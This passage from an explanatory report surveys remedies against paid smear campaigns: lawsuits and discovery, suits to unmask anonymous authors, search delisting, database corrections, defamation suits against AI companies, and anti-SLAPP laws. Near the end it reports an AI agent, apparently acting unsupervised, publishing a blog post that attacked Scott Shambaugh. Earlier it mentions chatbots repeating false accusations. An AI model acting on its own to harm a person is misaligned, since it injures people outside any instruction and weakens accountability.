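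The 2013 rules made it easier to punish ordinary critics as well as sellers of smears. They allowed prosecution for defamation once a false post had drawn 5,000 views or 500 reposts. Within weeks, police in Gansu province detained a 16-year-old boy who had questioned the official account of a man's death, then released him after a public outcry.

### What one lawsuit revealed about paying clients

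In many countries, each side in a lawsuit can demand the other's messages and invoices. This process, called discovery in American courts, can expose a client whom no takedown report would name. The fullest recent example is the litigation between the actress Blake Lively and Wayfarer Studios, the production company of Justin Baldoni, who directed and co-starred with her in the film *It Ends With Us*. Lively sued in December 2024, alleging that after she complained of sexual harassment, Baldoni, Wayfarer and their publicists ran a campaign to ruin her reputation. They countersued for defamation, calling her accusations false.

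Her amended complaint, *Lively v. Wayfarer* (2025), quotes text messages about prices. A crisis firm, The Agency Group, offered one package at $175,000 for three to four months. Another cost $25,000 a month for at least three months and covered social media accounts that would argue with critics. The firm's head promised that the work would be "most importantly untraceable". Lively's lawyers alleged that the firm then hired an outside consultant for the social media work. If so, the order passed from client to intermediary to operator, as in the invented case of the builder. The monthly rates, between $25,000 and about $58,000, are close to the figures the French agency's former project manager gave for the biggest contracts.

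A complaint contains messages that one side selected, and no jury ever weighed these. In April 2026 Judge Lewis Liman dismissed 10 of Lively's 13 claims (Meyer, 2026, *Blake Lively-Justin Baldoni Case Is an Employer Cautionary Tale*). He dismissed the sexual harassment claims partly because Lively was an independent contractor and not an employee. Two retaliation claims and one breach of contract claim survived. Liman thought some evidence might let a jury conclude that the production company had planned to destroy her career (Michigan Public, 2026, *Blake Lively's sexual harassment claims against Justin Baldoni tossed out*).

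The judge also refused to release the seller. The Agency Group had argued that it couldn't be liable because it had never employed Lively, IBTimes UK's *PR Firm Accused of Smear Campaign Against Blake Lively's Career Faces Trial* reports. Liman had already dismissed the outside consultant and his company, the sellers furthest from the client, in July 2025 because the New York court had no jurisdiction over them, according to Law360's *Wayfarer Studios LLC et al v. Lively et al* (2025).

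The parties settled on 7 May 2026, 11 days before the trial was due to start and 16 months after the suit began. Lively kept only her claim for costs and damages over the countersuit, which the judge had dismissed in June 2025. On 12 June 2026, Liman (2026), in *Wayfarer Studios LLC v. Lively*, awarded her legal fees, in an amount still to be set, but refused extra damages. No court decided whether there had been a smear campaign.

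Liman (2026), in *Lively v. Wayfarer Studios LLC*, ruled in January that the public could see what kinds of services the publicists had allegedly provided, but kept bank details and some information about the consultant's other clients sealed. If any of those clients had paid for an attack, the target would not learn of it from this case. Messages can also disappear before a court asks for them. Lively sought penalties against the defendants for using an auto-delete function on Signal, a messaging app, according to Law360's *Lively v. Wayfarer Studios LLC et al*.

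Lively also knew whom to suspect and could pay lawyers for a year and a half. Hazim Nada learned whom to sue only because hackers sent him Alp's files.

### Suing an unknown author

A target who can't name the author can still sue "John Doe" and ask a court to make the platforms identify the account holder, but this can be slow. In a related case, Stephanie Jones, whose public relations firm Jonesworks had worked for Wayfarer, found anonymous websites and social media accounts in May 2024 accusing her of abusing staff and leaking clients' secrets. She sued in New York that December and sent legal demands to Meta and Pinterest in March 2025. Both companies objected that the US Constitution protects anonymous speech.

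In *Jones v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered them on 11 August 2025 to identify the account holders. The judge accepted that the constitution presumptively protects anonymous authors. Jones could overcome that protection by presenting a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to win if nobody answered it, and by showing that her need for the names outweighed the authors' interest in staying hidden. She met both conditions. The order came eight months after she sued and 15 months after she found the sites, whereas the council in the builder's town decides in one month.

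Such an order produces the details the account holder gave and the internet addresses they logged in from. These can identify a careless employee or competitor, but if a freelancer bought the accounts, the phone numbers on them would be somebody else's. Foreign operators outside the United States have less legal protection because they don't have these constitutional rights, but they are harder to sue.

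A target may also learn of an article too late to sue, since New York and England generally allow one year to bring a defamation claim. Even a target who wins may get no money, because an award can be hard to collect from a defendant who doesn't take part in the case. The owner of the London Post, for example, didn't defend the case over its article on Ovik Mkrtchyan.

Suing also repeats the accusation in a public court record. Four women who sued the AI company xAI over fabricated sexual images won the right to stay anonymous (internetcases, 2026). Anonymity wouldn't suit the builder, who needs the council to see her named as the target of a false accusation.

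American law mostly protects platforms from liability for what their users post. In June 2026, however, a federal appeals court revived a suit that Mike Huckabee, a former governor of Arkansas, had filed two years earlier against a social media company over advertisements that falsely used his name to promote cannabis products. According to the law firm Wiley's *Third Circuit Revives Claims Related to Social Media Impersonation Ads* (2026), his claims rest on a state law against using people's names without permission. That law would be much harder to apply to a fake accusation than to a fake endorsement.

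### Search results and compliance databases

European data protection law offers a remedy that doesn't require finding the author. Since a 2014 European Court of Justice ruling, people in the EU have been able to ask a search engine to stop showing certain links in searches for their name. The request is free, and the company normally has a month to reply, which it can extend by two more. Google has agreed to delist roughly half the links people have asked it to remove.

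Proving an accusation false is harder. Two people in the investment business asked Google to delist critical articles published in 2015 by a website whose operator was accused of publishing negative stories and then offering to delete them for money. The Court of Justice ruled in December 2022 that a search engine must delist such an article if the person provides evidence that a significant part of it is manifestly inaccurate, even if they haven't first won a case against the publisher. In May 2023 Germany's highest civil court rejected the pair's request because they had not provided such evidence, but it ordered Google to remove thumbnail photographs of them.

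Under this test, the builder could probably get an article about an invented fraud conviction delisted, but not one that says she bullies her staff. The delisted article would stay online, and a search for her company's name might still find it. An AI assistant that searches the web may or may not omit the article, depending on how the assistant gets its results.

A compliance database is a better place to correct a falsehood, since one correction reaches every bank that uses it. Finsbury Park Mosque in London lost its HSBC account in 2014 and later discovered that World-Check, the database to which Alp allegedly sent tips, had linked it to terrorism. In February 2017 Thomson Reuters, which then owned World-Check, apologised in the High Court and paid the mosque £10,000 plus its legal costs. That took two and a half years, but a request can be much quicker, because European and British law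 lets people see what a company holds about them and demand corrections, normally within a month. They may have to guess which database to ask, because a bank that closes an account may not tell them.

### When an AI system repeats the falsehood

If an AI assistant repeats a smear, the target at least knows which company to sue, but American targets have not found it easy to win. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI in June 2023 after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist didn't believe the claim and never published it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned users about errors and partly because Walters had suffered no harm.

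Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is closer to the builder's position. It sued Google in 2025 because AI-written search summaries had wrongly said that the state's attorney general was suing the company. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts as a result. If it can prove that, it will have the evidence of harm that Walters lacked.

German courts can act faster. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued a temporary order to stop xAI's chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim that taxpayers funded the campaign group Campact. A similar order could help the builder within her month. But the AI systems in these cases apparently made the errors on their own. If an assistant accurately summarises a planted article and links to it, the company can argue that it only reported what a website had published, and courts have not yet settled the limits of that defence.

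### The same tools in powerful hands

Each remedy for false accusations can also suppress true ones. Eliminalia sold this as a service, using bogus copyright complaints. Executives connected with one of the Indian hacking firms persuaded a Delhi court to order a Reuters investigation removed worldwide, including the Internet Archive's copy. Reuters took the story down in December 2023 and restored it in October 2024, after the court lifted the order. The lawmakers who want the firms blacklisted also complain of continuing lawsuits against Google, Meta, Microsoft and The New Yorker.

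Researchers who expose influence campaigns can face lawsuits themselves. *Happy July 4 We Beat Stephen Miller in Court* (DiResta, 2026) describes a suit accusing the Stanford team and others of helping to censor conservatives. After three years, a federal judge dismissed it on 1 July 2026 for lack of standing and jurisdiction, and found that the evidence gathered didn't support the claim. DiResta was a defendant and so isn't a neutral source, but the length of the case isn't in dispute.

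Lawyers call a suit meant to exhaust a critic a SLAPP, short for strategic lawsuit against public participation. Many American states let a defendant ask for early dismissal and recover legal fees. Wayfarer had also sued The New York Times over its reporting on the dispute, and after that suit failed, a court ordered the company to pay the newspaper $171,000, according to Bryant (2026), in *Justin Baldoni's Wayfarer Must Pay $170K in Damages*. Judge Liman awarded Lively her fees under a newer California law that protects people who report harassment without malice. He didn't find that Wayfarer had sued in bad faith. The company had plausibly alleged malice but produced no evidence of it.

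The European Union adopted its own directive in April 2024, and member states had until 7 May 2026 to write it into national law. Supporters call it Daphne's Law after Daphne Caruana Galizia, a Maltese journalist who faced more than 40 libel suits when a car bomb killed her in 2017. Under the directive, courts can dismiss a manifestly unfounded claim early, make the claimant put up money for the defendant's costs, and impose penalties. They can also refuse to enforce an abusive judgment from outside the EU. The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element, so a Maltese minister's suit against a Maltese journalist over a purely local story may fall outside it, unless Malta chooses to go further.

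These protections can also protect paid smears. California's general anti-SLAPP law pauses discovery once a defendant asks for dismissal, and requires the claimant to show a probability of winning. Honest critics need that pause, but it can also keep a target from learning that a critic was paid, which leaves the target with less evidence to survive the motion. A court could reduce the problem by first allowing a few narrow questions, such as whether anybody paid for the article.

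### One freelancer, or no seller at all

Most of these measures work only if someone can identify the seller. The table compares a firm, a freelancer running an open-weight model, and a campaign with no seller because the client runs the agent.

| Measure | Time in a documented case | Against a firm | Against a freelancer | With no seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions or blacklist | Six years from exposure to request (BellTroX) | Weak if a state pays it | Almost useless | Useless |
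| Professional expulsion | Two months (Bell Pottinger) | Strong if it has respectable clients | Useless | Useless |
| Prosecution | Over a year (Erma) | Strong where police act | Only if police can find them | Possible against the client |
| Suit to identify the author | Eight months to an order (Jones) | Good | Only if they were careless | Good if the client was careless |
| Delisting | One to three months, or years in court | Works | Works | Works |
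| Database correction | A month on request, or years in court | Works | Works | Works |
| Suit against an AI company | Two years and lost (Walters) | Uncertain | Uncertain | Uncertain |

A blacklist is weakest against open-weight models. It can stop an American company from serving a blacklisted firm, but it can't stop a freelancer from using a model they have already downloaded. Delisting and database correction still work because they address the accusation, whoever made it. However, they only repair damage and don't deter future clients.

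A rival bidder who runs a smear without a seller can be easier to catch, since the evidence may be on the bidder's own laptop. The targeted builder can also guess who wanted the contract, while a politician with hundreds of enemies can't narrow down the suspects that way. American prosecutors have pursued a company whose own staff attacked its critics. In 2019 eBay employees harassed a Massachusetts couple who wrote a newsletter about the company. They sent the couple threats from fake accounts and had live cockroaches delivered to their home. Several of the employees went to prison, and in 2024 eBay agreed to pay a $3 million criminal penalty. Crude threats like these are much easier to prosecute than one article in a fake local newspaper.

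Scott Shambaugh has even less to base a claim on, because apparently nobody ordered the post in which an agent attacked him. He could argue that it is careless to give an agent a blog and leave it unsupervised, but defamation law developed around people who decide to publish something. If courts accept the excuse that the agent acted on its own, clients who paid for a smear will use it too.
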